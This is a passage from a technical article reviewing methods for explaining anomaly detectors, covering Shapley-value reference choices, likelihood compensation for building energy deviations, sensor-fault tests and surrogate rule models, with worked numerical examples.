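To test explanations against known answers, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million rows in which feature 5 was the sum of features 1 and 2, and feature 6 was the sum of features 3 and 4. They created 5,000 anomalies by replacing one of the sums with a random number. They built autoencoders by hand that encoded the relation exactly. One computed feature 5 from features 1 and 2, and another computed feature 1 from features 5 and 2. Both detected the same broken sum, but the error appeared in feature 5 in one network and in feature 1 in the other. Antwarg and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as correct if it included all three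 features in the relation. All but seven of the 5,000 explanations did, and using a larger background set added the missing feature to those seven.

They also replaced a randomly chosen feature with noise, retrained the autoencoder, and checked how high the noise feature ranked in the explanations. They did this on records of card transactions and of simulated network intrusions. SHAP ranked the noise significantly lower than LIME did on both datasets and for every way of selecting the explanatory features.

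In the last test, they took 400 anomalies from each dataset, replaced each feature listed in an explanation with either its average or the autoencoder's reconstructed value, and measured the anomaly score again.

| Features replaced | Card fraud, average | Card fraud, reconstructed | Intrusions, average | Intrusions, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
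| Feature with the largest error | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

Antwarg and colleagues conclude that SHAP reduced the score significantly more than LIME or random features on both datasets. SHAP does have the lowest score of the three methods in every column, but on card fraud it removed only slightly more of the score than random features did, 31% against 28%. LIME removed less than either. On the intrusion data, replacing SHAP's features with their averages raised the score slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0006, and replacing LIME's more than quadrupled it. This substitution can raise the score because a feature's average, though ordinary on its own, can be very unusual alongside the other values in the same row.

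Four experts at a car manufacturer also used the explanations to review 114 suspicious warranty claims and said the explanations showed them where to look first. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so the interviews show that the explanations were plausible and perhaps convenient, but do not establish whether they were faithful.

### When the output is a vector

Running one explanation per badly copied feature produces a table of explanations. The alternative is to combine the outputs into one number. Many networks without labels force this choice, because an analyst wants to explain the encoder, whose output is a vector of numbers with no individual meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, propose the target function

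$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain, $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy, and $f_j$ is the $j$-th number that the encoder returns. The weights $f_j(x)$ stay fixed while $\tilde{x}$ varies, so components that are strongly active for $x$ count most and inactive ones drop out. An analyst can apply SHAP to this function, or any other attribution method that is linear in the function it explains. With SHAP, the attributions add up to the squared length of the encoder's output for $x$, minus a baseline.

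Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the construction on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Masking the features with the highest attributions moved the encoder's output much further than masking random features, and the first few features masked caused most of that movement.

The target function and the test measure different things, however. Suppose the encoder returns (2, 1) for the original and (3, −1) for an altered copy. The inner product with the original's vector is 5 in both cases, so the target function does not change, even though the vector has moved by more than 2. The target function depends only on the component along the original vector, so movement at right angles to that vector has no effect on it.

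They also trained separate encoders to copy digits, remove noise from them, fill in missing parts, and classify them. The maps of important pixels from any two of these encoders had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44. An engineer who replaces a plain autoencoder with one trained to remove noise should therefore expect different explanations, even if both detect the same anomalies.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explained representations rather than anomaly scores, but their construction also works on the vector of reconstruction errors, whose squared length is the total error. For the averaging network and the input (3, 1), with a reference of 0, it gives 3 and −1, the same values we got by explaining the total error directly.

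### What should replace a feature in an anomaly

Shapley values need a rule for absent features whatever the target, and anomalies make that rule harder to choose. Takeishi and Kawahara argue in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2023, a retitled revision of their 2020 paper on anomaly interpretation) that a good reference has to depend on both the input and the features that are still present. For example, if the outdoor temperature is 30 degrees, a normal value for a building's cooling load is high. If the temperature is absent instead, its normal value depends on the load. A fixed background set can't supply both values. Another group chose references from training rows similar to the input, which adapts them to the input but still uses the same values for every set of absent features.

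Conditional averaging adapts to both. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) computes the conditional average exactly for principal component analysis, a linear compression method, by using a version of PCA that specifies a full probability distribution. Few detectors provide such a distribution. Takeishi and Kawahara add that conditioning on an anomalous value may not be very meaningful, because a distribution learned from normal data is unreliable far from that data.

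Their own rule asks how low the score could go if the absent features were free to change:

$$v(S) = \min_{y}\; e(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_S = x_S,\;\; y \in M_x$$

The features in $S$ keep their observed values, and the others take the values that make the whole input look most normal, within a neighbourhood $M_x$ of the original. If the score stays high, the features in $S$ are anomalous by themselves. If it falls to nearly zero, some normal input nearby has the same values for the features in $S$. The rule needs only a detector whose score has usable gradients, and no training data.

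A suitable neighbourhood is hard to specify by hand, so Takeishi and Kawahara replace it with a penalty that grows as the absent features move away from their original values. A full calculation would still need one minimisation for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. They solve only $d + 1$ of them, one with every feature free and one with each single feature fixed. For larger sets of fixed features, they fill in the absent features by averaging those solutions. On a dataset with nine features and a slow detector, this shortcut cut the time per input from 1,070 seconds to 18. It barely changed accuracy on the two datasets small enough to check.

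### Results on six datasets

Takeishi and Kawahara used six public datasets with between 6 and 274 features, including thyroid tests, network intrusions and heart recordings. They trained four detectors on each dataset. The first was a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. The second and third used a variational autoencoder, scored by its reconstruction error in one and by a bound on the likelihood of the input in the other. The fourth was DAGMM, which fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's compressed data and reconstruction errors.

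They made each anomaly by shifting one feature of a normal row by one to two standard deviations, or flipping it in the binary dataset. Each attribution method then ranked the features. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the shifted feature always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table gives the median over the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, along with the share of anomalies whose shifted feature ranked in the top three.

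| Method | What stands in for absent features | Median reciprocal rank | Median share in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeishi and Kawahara's method | Values that minimise the score nearby | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Kernel SHAP, adapted | The 8 nearest training rows | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | The training mean | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Anomaly contribution explainer | Small perturbations, with a linear surrogate | 0.48 | 0.51 |
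| Kernel SHAP | 8 cluster centres, the same for every input | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Distance moved | The change that makes the input look normal | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The two versions of Kernel SHAP give the clearest evidence for the argument about references, because they differ only in the rows that supply replacement values. Adapting those rows to the input doubled the median from 0.36 to 0.72. Minimising the score improved on that by only 0.04. Integrated gradients, which adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a reference to the input, came close with one fixed reference. So a fixed reference hurts some methods and detectors, but an explanation that uses one can still be good.

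For the variational autoencoder, simply ranking features by their individual reconstruction errors matched Takeishi and Kawahara's method on two datasets, beat it on two and lost on two, usually by small margins. For the Gaussian mixture, scoring each feature separately did much worse than their method. On Musk, a dataset with 166 features that describe molecules, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.08, against 0.97 for theirs. Takeishi and Kawahara found DAGMM's score relatively difficult to attribute, especially with ten or more features, and suspect this is because the score is far from a sum of separate contributions.

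For real anomalies, the responsible feature was unknown. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore trained a classifier to separate known anomalies from normal rows and used the feature with the largest Kernel SHAP attribution as the reference answer. They kept only cases where that attribution was at least twice the next largest, which left enough cases in three datasets. Their method agreed well with the reference answers on the thyroid data, scoring 0.68 to 0.91 depending on the detector, and moderately on the intrusion data. On Musk it scored only 0.01 to 0.14, while the distance each feature had to move, the weakest method in the earlier test, scored about 0.64. They couldn't explain the reversal. Because the reference answers were SHAP explanations of a different model, disagreement with them may be weak evidence about faithfulness to the detector. Takeishi and Kawahara recommend using several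 attribution methods together.

### Four exact answers for one anomaly

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what each rule for absent features does. Take the same two features as before, standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, but replace the autoencoder's error with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data while allowing for correlation:

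$$e(x) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19} = x_1^2 + \frac{(x_2 - 0.9\,x_1)^2}{0.19}$$

The input (3, 0) scores 9/0.19 = 47.4. Normal inputs score 2 on average, and only one in a thousand scores above 13.8. The second form of the equation splits the 47.4 into 9 points from the unusual value of feature 1 and 38.4 from the gap between feature 2 and its predicted value of 2.7 given feature 1.

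The table gives the score under each rule for every set of present features. Each feature's attribution is the average of what it adds to the score when it comes first and when it comes second.

| Rule for absent features | Neither present | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both | Attribution to 1 | Attribution to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference of 0 | 0 | 47.4 | 0 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0 |
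| Marginal averaging | 2 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 47.4 | 46.4 | −1.0 |
| Conditional averaging | 2 | 10 | 1 | 47.4 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| Unrestricted minimisation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 19.2 |

With a reference of 0, feature 2 can't get any credit, whatever the detector, because its value equals the reference and removing it changes nothing. The reference is the average, so the result measures how much the score would fall if each feature moved to its average.

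Marginal averaging replaces feature 2 with a random draw. The square of that draw is 1 on average, so the expected score with only feature 1 present is (9 + 1)/0.19 = 52.6, which is higher than the score of the anomaly itself. Half of all random draws fit a feature 1 value of 3 better than 0 does, but the score squares the misfit, so the worse draws raise the average more than the better ones lower it. Feature 2 therefore gets a small negative attribution, as if it had made the input slightly more normal. This attribution correctly describes how 0 compares with a random value, but it would mislead anyone who expected feature 2 to be near 2.7.

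Conditional averaging draws feature 2 from the values that normally accompany a 3, which lie around 2.7. The expected score is then 9 + 1 = 10. Adding the observed 0 raises it by 37.4, so feature 2 now gets a large share. Minimisation sets feature 2 to exactly 2.7, which gives a score of 9. Its attributions each differ from the conditional ones by 1 because its baseline is the lowest possible score instead of the average.

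The minimisation in the table is unrestricted, whereas Takeishi and Kawahara keep the absent features near their original values. If each absent feature can move by at most 1, the score becomes 7.4 with neither feature present, 24.2 with only feature 1 and 21.1 with only feature 2. The attributions become 21.6 and 18.4. They add up to 40 because no input that close to (3, 0) scores below 7.4. The size of the neighbourhood is therefore another choice that must be reported with an explanation.

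Minimisation has an advantage that the table doesn't show: unlike conditional averaging, it reflects the correlation between features only as far as the detector has learned it. If the score were just $x_1^2$, conditional averaging would still give feature 2 an attribution of −0.4, because its value carries information about feature 1. Janzing and colleagues reject conditional averaging for this reason. Unrestricted minimisation would give feature 2 exactly zero, because changing feature 2 can't lower a score that doesn't depend on it.

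### When the relation between features is what broke

All four pairs of attributions are exact, so fidelity can't decide between them. Most of the anomaly is a mismatch between two values, and none of the four has a place to record a mismatch. Shapley values have to divide it between the features. The part that belongs to the pair is the amount left over after each feature's separate effect:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

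This quantity is 38.4 under both conditional averaging and minimisation, and the Shapley formula gives half of it, 19.2, to each feature. It is 0 with a reference of 0, and −8.5 with marginal averaging. The broken relation shows up only under the rules that let absent features adjust to the present ones.

A clearer case is (1.5, −1.5), where both values are ordinary and only the combination is strange. Tripathi describes such accounting entries as possible signs of collusion. The input scores 45. By symmetry, every rule splits the credit equally, and a reference of 0 and unrestricted minimisation both give 22.5 to each feature. Two independent features that were each 4.7 standard deviations from their averages would get the same attributions, so an auditor who saw only the two numbers would look for two extreme values and find none. An explanation of such an anomaly should report the pair's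 share separately. With minimisation, the shares would be 2.25 for each feature alone and 40.5 for the relation between them.

Even that wouldn't identify the faulty feature. The input (3, 0) could come from a normal (0, 0) whose first sensor jumped, or from a normal (3, 2.7) whose second sensor stuck at zero. The detector receives the same input in both cases, so any attribution method gives the same result and can't be right about the fault both times. If the first sensor jumped, unrestricted minimisation gives the healthy second sensor 40% of the score, however large the jump. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) found in simulations with correlated sensors that a similar test flags the healthy sensor as faulty more often as the disturbance grows.

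The two sets of experiments above handled this ambiguity in opposite ways. Antwarg and colleagues overwrote a sum and accepted only explanations that named every member of the broken relation, whereas Takeishi and Kawahara shifted a feature and accepted only that feature. An explanation that ranked the three members of a broken sum equally would pass the first test and do poorly on the second, even if it described the detector equally accurately in both.

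## Building energy monitoring: explaining a deviation instead of a prediction

A building manager can use a regression model to predict electricity use from the weather, the hour and the day of the week, then compare each prediction with the meter. If the model predicts 5 units and the meter reads 50, the manager wants to know which input is responsible for the gap. An autoencoder computes its anomaly score from its input alone, but this gap also depends on the meter reading, which is not one of the regression model's inputs.

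Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, study this problem for a manager who can query the model but has no access to its internals or training data, as often happens when a vendor supplies the system. The obvious function to explain is the deviation, $f(x) - y$, where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $y$ is the reading. They prove that the attributions LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients give for this function do not depend on $y$, and they call such methods deviation-agnostic.

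### Why the reading cancels

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, explain the change in a model's output between a reference input $x^0$ and the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the model's average slope in feature $i$ along the straight line from the reference to the input. Multiplying it by the change in feature $i$ gives that feature's attribution, and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$.

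The proof for each method takes a few lines, because $y$ stays fixed while the inputs vary.

- LIME fits a line to the target's values at altered copies of the input. Subtracting $y$ lowers all these values equally, so the line's intercept changes but its slopes don't. LIME's penalty applies only to the slopes, so it doesn't change either.
- Every term of a Shapley value is a difference, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Both parts contain $-y$, which cancels. This holds for a fixed reference and for marginal or conditional averaging, since the average of a constant is the constant.
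- Integrated gradients use only slopes, and $f(x) - y$ has the same slope in every input as $f(x)$.

The model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ predicts 5 at the input (1, 3). With a reference of (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute 2 to the first input and 3 to the second. These attributions stay the same whether the meter reads 5, which means nothing is wrong, or 50. They correctly explain why the model predicted 5 instead of 0, but the manager asked why the meter reading differs from the prediction.

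### Explaining the squared error

The cancellation depends on the target function. With the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$ as the target, $y$ no longer drops out of the differences.

| Inputs present | Prediction | Squared error if y = 5 | Squared error if y = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Only the first | 2 | 9 | 2,304 |
| Only the second | 3 | 4 | 2,209 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 2,025 |

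The Shapley values are −10 and −15 for a reading of 5, and −190 and −285 for a reading of 50. They now depend on the reading, but they describe the change in error from the reference. At $y = 5$ the model is exactly right, yet both inputs get nonzero attributions because the reference prediction of 0 would have been wrong. At $y = 50$ both attributions are negative because the model's prediction of 5 is closer to the reading than 0 is. The two sum to −475 and leave the remaining error of 2,025 unexplained.

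Changing the reference can even change the signs of the attributions. The input (2, 1) also gives a prediction of 5. With that input as the reference and a reading of 50, the attributions are 180 and −180, which add up to zero although the model's error is the same as before.

The reading also affects less than the numbers suggest. Because Shapley values are linear in the target function,

$$\phi_i\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \phi_i\big[f^2\big] - 2y\,\phi_i\big[f\big]$$

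In the example, this gives $2(5 - 2y)$ and $3(5 - 2y)$. The reading sets a common multiplier, so the inputs always get 40% and 60% of the total. A reading can change the ranking only if the inputs interact in the model.

*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) applies Shapley values to a prediction loss in this way. It starts from the loss of a null model, which uses no features, and divides the change in loss among the features. This is a sensible way to find which features improve a model's predictions, but it doesn't identify what was unusual about one bad day.

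Idé and Abe's theorem is therefore as much about the target function as about the three methods. Their anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the reading. For normally distributed errors of known variance, this is the squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. In their experiments they gave the rival methods the plain deviation to explain, so the comparisons don't show how those methods would have done with the anomaly score.

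### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, had earlier proposed a way to use the reading without choosing a reference input. Likelihood compensation looks for small corrections to the inputs that would make the observed reading likely, and uses the correction to each input as its attribution. The corrections $\delta$ minimise

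$$\frac{\big[y - f(x+\delta)\big]^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term is small when the model's prediction for the corrected input matches the reading. The variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which comes from the model's errors on similar test cases, sets how large a mismatch counts as normal. The other two terms keep the corrections small, and the last one also sets many of them to exactly zero.

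The search starts near $\delta = 0$. It estimates the model's slope by querying nearby points, moves the inputs in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the reading, and sets any very small correction to zero. It stops when the prediction matches the reading or when the slope flattens out, which can happen if no nearby input would produce that reading.

*Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) gives exact results for the model $f = 2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the input (0.5, 0). The model predicts 0 there, so a reading of 0 is normal and readings of 1 and −1 are anomalies.

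| Method | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LIME | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 |
| Likelihood compensation | −0.17, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |

Only likelihood compensation separates the three cases. Its correction of −0.17 moves the first input to 0.33, where the model does predict 1.

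Idé and Abe count independence from a reference input among the method's advantages, but the penalties require a similar choice. In the linear example with a reading of 50, the corrections have to raise the prediction by 45. If only the squared penalty applies and it is very weak, they are 18 and 9. If only the absolute penalty applies, they are 22.5 and 0, because the first input can close the gap with half the change the second would need. The corrections also depend on the units. Recording the first input in units a hundred times smaller changes its coefficient from 2 to 0.02, and the squared penalty then puts almost the whole correction, about 45, on the second input. Idé and Abe recommend first rescaling every input to unit variance, which makes the result reproducible but is still a choice about which corrections count as small.

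The method also assumes that the model's errors are roughly normally distributed and that the reading is roughly right. If the meter is broken, the second assumption fails, and likelihood compensation corrects the inputs to match a false reading. Idé and Abe reply that the problem is ill-posed for any attribution method when the reading is far outside the assumed range of error. That may be true, but a manager who gets an alarm still can't assume that the meter works.

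### What the benchmarks compare

Idé and Abe took the five largest outliers from each of three public datasets, which cover Boston house prices, California house values and the progression of diabetes. They measured how closely other methods agreed with likelihood compensation on the most important quarter of the inputs and on the signs of the attributions. A score of 1 means full agreement.

| Dataset | Top inputs: LIME | Top inputs: integrated gradients | Top inputs: Shapley | Signs: LIME | Signs: integrated gradients | Signs: Shapley |
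|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| California | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The methods mostly pick the same inputs but disagree more about direction, especially on the California data. The sign score can overstate agreement because it counts an input as a match whenever either method gives it zero. Measuring only how far each input lies from its average did much worse at finding the same top inputs, scoring 0.2 to 0.3. One California district had an unusually high number of people per household, but this barely affected the predicted house value, and all the methods that query the model gave that input almost no weight.

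For the largest diabetes outlier, likelihood compensation gave body-mass index a large negative score, while LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave it a positive one. Both signs are correct. The positive scores reflect that a higher index raises the model's prediction. But this patient's disease had progressed less than the model predicted, so a lower index would have fitted the outcome better, which is why likelihood compensation's score is negative.

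The comparison measures the other methods against likelihood compensation, so the scores can't show that likelihood compensation is more accurate. None of the three datasets has a known faulty input. Takeishi and Kawahara's test did have known answers, and the closest equivalent to likelihood compensation in that test, the distance each feature had to move, did worst overall.

The case against Shapley values is stronger on computing time and stability. On the Boston data, which has 13 inputs, Idé and colleagues took about an hour on a laptop to compute exact Shapley values for one outlier, and a few seconds to compute likelihood compensation. The three largest Shapley values varied by 35.3% of their mean when the data were resampled. Sampling the feature subsets would save time, but Shapley values would still need data to average over, and the manager in this setting doesn't have any.

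A correction of zero can mean either that the input's value is normal or that the model hardly uses that input. Idé and Abe's successor method, generative perturbation analysis, addresses this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution for each correction. An input that hardly affects the prediction tends to get a broad distribution centred on zero.

### The office building

An office building in India motivated the work. A commercial tool predicted the building's total power use from 12 weather and time variables, and the researchers had one month of hourly test data. The anomaly score rose sharply on 2 October and again on 18–20 October. The researchers computed one set of corrections for each day and applied it to all 24 hours together.

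Around Thursday 19 October, likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that the building was using power as if it were a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. Idé and Abe concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked full calendar information. LIME's scores showed little beyond the usual weekly pattern. Idé and Abe left out Shapley values and integrated gradients because they had no training data or natural reference, although the month of test data could have supplied a rough reference.

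This diagnosis was useful, but someone had to check a calendar to complete it. The model had no holiday input, so no attribution to its inputs could identify the cause. The highlighted inputs were only the nearest substitutes. The corrections also may not describe a possible day, since the method treats the weekend indicators as continuous numbers and can code a Thursday as partly a Saturday.

The evidence that the method helped operators is thin. At the start of the project, the researchers interviewed 10 professionals about what explanations they needed, and they report that professionals highly appreciated the resulting insights. They didn't measure whether anyone found causes faster or more often. They had also chosen the penalties to produce the sparsity and scale that the domain experts preferred, so the experts' approval is weaker evidence of faithfulness.

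### Deciding whether one sensor is faulty

Some operators want a yes-or-no answer about each sensor more than a list of attributions. Blum and colleagues asked whether Shapley values are a good basis for that decision. They used the characteristic function

$$v(S) = -\ln p(x_S)$$

where $p(x_S)$ is the probability density of the readings in $S$ under normal operation. Each set of sensors has its own density, so the analyst never has to fill in absent readings, but $N$ sensors require about $2^N$ densities. This resembles an approach that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, in which the analyst retrains the model for every subset of features.

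If the sensors are independent, the density of a group is the product of the individual densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Adding sensor $i$ to any group then raises $v$ by the same amount, $v(\{i\})$, so the Shapley value is $v(\{i\})$. A test that uses only that sensor makes the same decisions as the Shapley test with a fraction of the computation. In 12 simulated settings with 20 million runs each, both tests had identical error rates, such as 0.87% when an attack added 10 to the reading of a sensor with a standard deviation of 2.

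Blum and colleagues then simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. As the attack grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor approached one. The single-sensor test doesn't use the second reading, so its false-alarm rate stayed constant.

The formula explains the failure. With readings $z_1$ and $z_2$ in standard deviations from their means and a correlation of $\rho$,

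$$\phi_1 = \frac{z_1^2}{4} + \frac{(z_1 - \rho z_2)^2}{4(1-\rho^2)} + \text{constant}$$

The second term is half the penalty for the mismatch between the sensors. If the first sensor reads its mean and the second is off by $a$ standard deviations, this term adds $0.44a^2$ to the healthy first sensor's value, which exceeds any fixed threshold when $a$ is large enough.

However, the attacked sensor's value rises by $0.94a^2$, more than twice as much. With two sensors, the difference between the Shapley values is always $v(\{2\}) - v(\{1\})$, so ranking the sensors by Shapley value or by single-sensor score gives the same order. The failure comes from applying a threshold to each Shapley value separately. An operator who inspected the highest-ranked sensor first would do equally well with either score.

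The proof covers only cases where $v$ is a sum of single-sensor terms, which include independent sensors. Sensors in a building are seldom independent; temperature and humidity, for example, tend to vary together. For dependent sensors, Blum and colleagues simulate one normally distributed pair but give no proof, and they leave other choices of $v$ to future work.

The simulated attacks also suit the single-sensor test, because adding a large constant makes the attacked reading extreme by itself. The test can't detect an anomaly like the earlier (1.5, −1.5), where only the combination is strange. For (3, 0), it would point to the first sensor even if the actual fault were the second sensor sticking at zero.

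## Rules and classifiers trained on a detector's own flags

Attributions explain one alarm at a time. An operator who wants to know what a detector flags in general needs a global surrogate, such as a decision tree or a rule set. A common shortcut is to label each record as flagged or not by applying a threshold to its anomaly score, train a classifier on those labels, and then explain the classifier. Researchers call these pseudo-labels because they come from a model and nobody has checked them. *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection in Mental Healthcare* (2025) labels billing records this way, using the scores of an autoencoder and an isolation forest.

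### How isolation forest scores a record

*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) describes isolation forest as usually the first choice for anomaly detection. It builds many random trees, each from a small random sample of the records. At every step, the algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a cut point at random between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the records there. It continues until each record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual records tend to end up alone after few splits. *AICCE* (2026), which tests whether rule violations show up as outliers, gives the standard score:

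$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the number of splits that $x$ passes through in one tree, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the trees, and $c(n)$ is the typical number for a sample of $n$ records. With the common sample size of 256, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A record that passes through 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that passes through 4 scores 0.76.

### The threshold creates the labels

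The formula does not set the threshold above which a record counts as an anomaly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) sets the expected share of anomalies to 5%, so about 5% of records lie above the threshold. *AICCE* sets the threshold to match the known rate of violations.

Changing a detector's threshold can change which features are needed to explain its flags. Suppose a detector scores each payment from 0 to 1 for how unusual the amount is and from 0 to 0.7 for how unusual the hour is, then uses the larger score. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule "amount score above 0.8" reproduces every flag, because the hour score never gets that high. With a threshold of 0.6, a perfect rule set has to include the hour. Both rule sets have perfect fidelity to the flags, and the detector's scoring is the same, but an auditor who saw only the first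 would conclude that the detector ignores the time of day.

Flags also don't show whether a payment's score barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. Fitting the surrogate to the score keeps that information. In *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026), astronomers trained an ensemble of trees to predict an autoencoder's reconstruction error, then applied SHAP to it. But high scores are still rare, so a surrogate can fit well on average but poorly on flagged cases. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) uses oversampling to counter this imbalance when training rules to predict anomaly scores.

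### Why 99% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 records. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it on the other 9,900, or 99%. Another surrogate reproduces 80 of the 100 flags, misses 20, and flags 80 records that the detector did not. It disagrees with the detector on 100 records, so its agreement is also 99%.

| Measure | Never flags | Reproduces 80 flags, adds 80 |
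|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Recall: share of the detector's flags reproduced | 0% | 80% |
| Precision: share of the surrogate's flags that match | undefined | 50% |
| Share of unflagged records left unflagged | 100% | 99.2% |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of the second and fourth rows | 50% | 89.6% |
| F1: combines precision and recall | 0 | 0.62 |

Recall, balanced accuracy and F1 all distinguish the two surrogates. Another popular measure is the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen flagged record above a randomly chosen unflagged one, with ties counting half. For a surrogate that outputs only yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

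The AUC doesn't depend on how rare flags are, which is useful, but it can be high even when most of a surrogate's flags are false alarms. A surrogate that reproduced 90 of the 100 flags and wrongly flagged 990 other records would have an AUC of 0.90, about the same as the surrogate in the right-hand column, but only one in twelve of its flags would match the detector's. An analyst should report precision and recall alongside the AUC.

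### PROTEUS: a surrogate with few features

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021), in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, built PROTEUS, a system that imitates a detector using at most ten features. They wanted a surrogate that also works on new records, so most of the design concerns estimating the surrogate's performance when the detector has flagged few records.

1. Run the detector and convert its scores to flags.
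2. Add up to ten slightly altered copies of each flagged record, keeping only copies that the detector also flags.
3. Try many combinations of a feature-selection method and a classifier.
4. Compare them by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. Each flagged record stays in the same part as its copies, so the classifier never trains on a near-duplicate of a test record.
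5. Lower the winner's estimated AUC, because the best of many attempts owes some of its result to luck.
6. Retrain the winning combination on all the data.

The correction for luck mattered most. Removing it raised the sum of squared gaps between estimated and actual AUC from 0.05 to 0.88 across 258 combinations of dataset, detector and selection method.

Myrtakis and colleagues tested PROTEUS on three detectors: isolation forest, LOF (based on local density) and LODA (based on random projections). Their synthetic data had 867 records, 10 anomalies and 5 relevant features, and they added up to 95 irrelevant features. PROTEUS found nearly all the relevant features, and at least half of the features it selected were relevant. Its AUC for predicting the detectors' flags, averaged over the three detectors, never fell below 0.96. On three real datasets, this average stayed at or above 0.8, even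 with 2,570 features, 90% of them irrelevant.

The synthetic result is based on very few cases, since a held-out 30% of the data contains only about three anomalies. Myrtakis and colleagues also ran the detectors before adding the irrelevant features. This gave them a known answer to test against, but in practice a detector would receive those features too, and its score would partly depend on them.

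Myrtakis and colleagues also examined records on which PROTEUS and a detector disagreed. About half of the records flagged only by the detector were truly normal, and about 18% of those flagged only by PROTEUS were truly anomalous. They suggest using these disagreements to find the detector's mistakes. That may be useful for detection, but for an explanation every disagreement is an error, even when the surrogate is right about the record.

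### Rules for a detector that has seen only normal data

Pseudo-labels are harder to use in network security because a good intrusion detector trained only on normal traffic flags almost none of it, which leaves a classifier with hardly any flags to learn from. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, solve this by querying the detector beyond the training data. Their rules describe normal traffic, and the surrogate flags any record that matches none of them.

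The method first divides the normal records into groups with an Interior Clustering Tree, which chooses splits by the detector's average output on each side, where a standard decision tree would use labels. It stops splitting a group when the outputs in it are nearly equal or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Compositional Boundary Exploration then draws the smallest box around each group's normal records and searches outwards from each face. It samples points just outside, queries the detector, keeps the points that look least normal, and moves further in the direction that makes them look even less normal. The new limit for that feature is the point where the detector first raises a flag. If the output barely changes, the rule sets no limit on that feature.

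Li and colleagues tested the rules on four detectors and three collections of network traffic. Robustness in the table measures how well the surrogate's output withstands small input changes that don't change the detector's output. They also report correctness, the share of outputs that are right about the traffic, for two of the collections.

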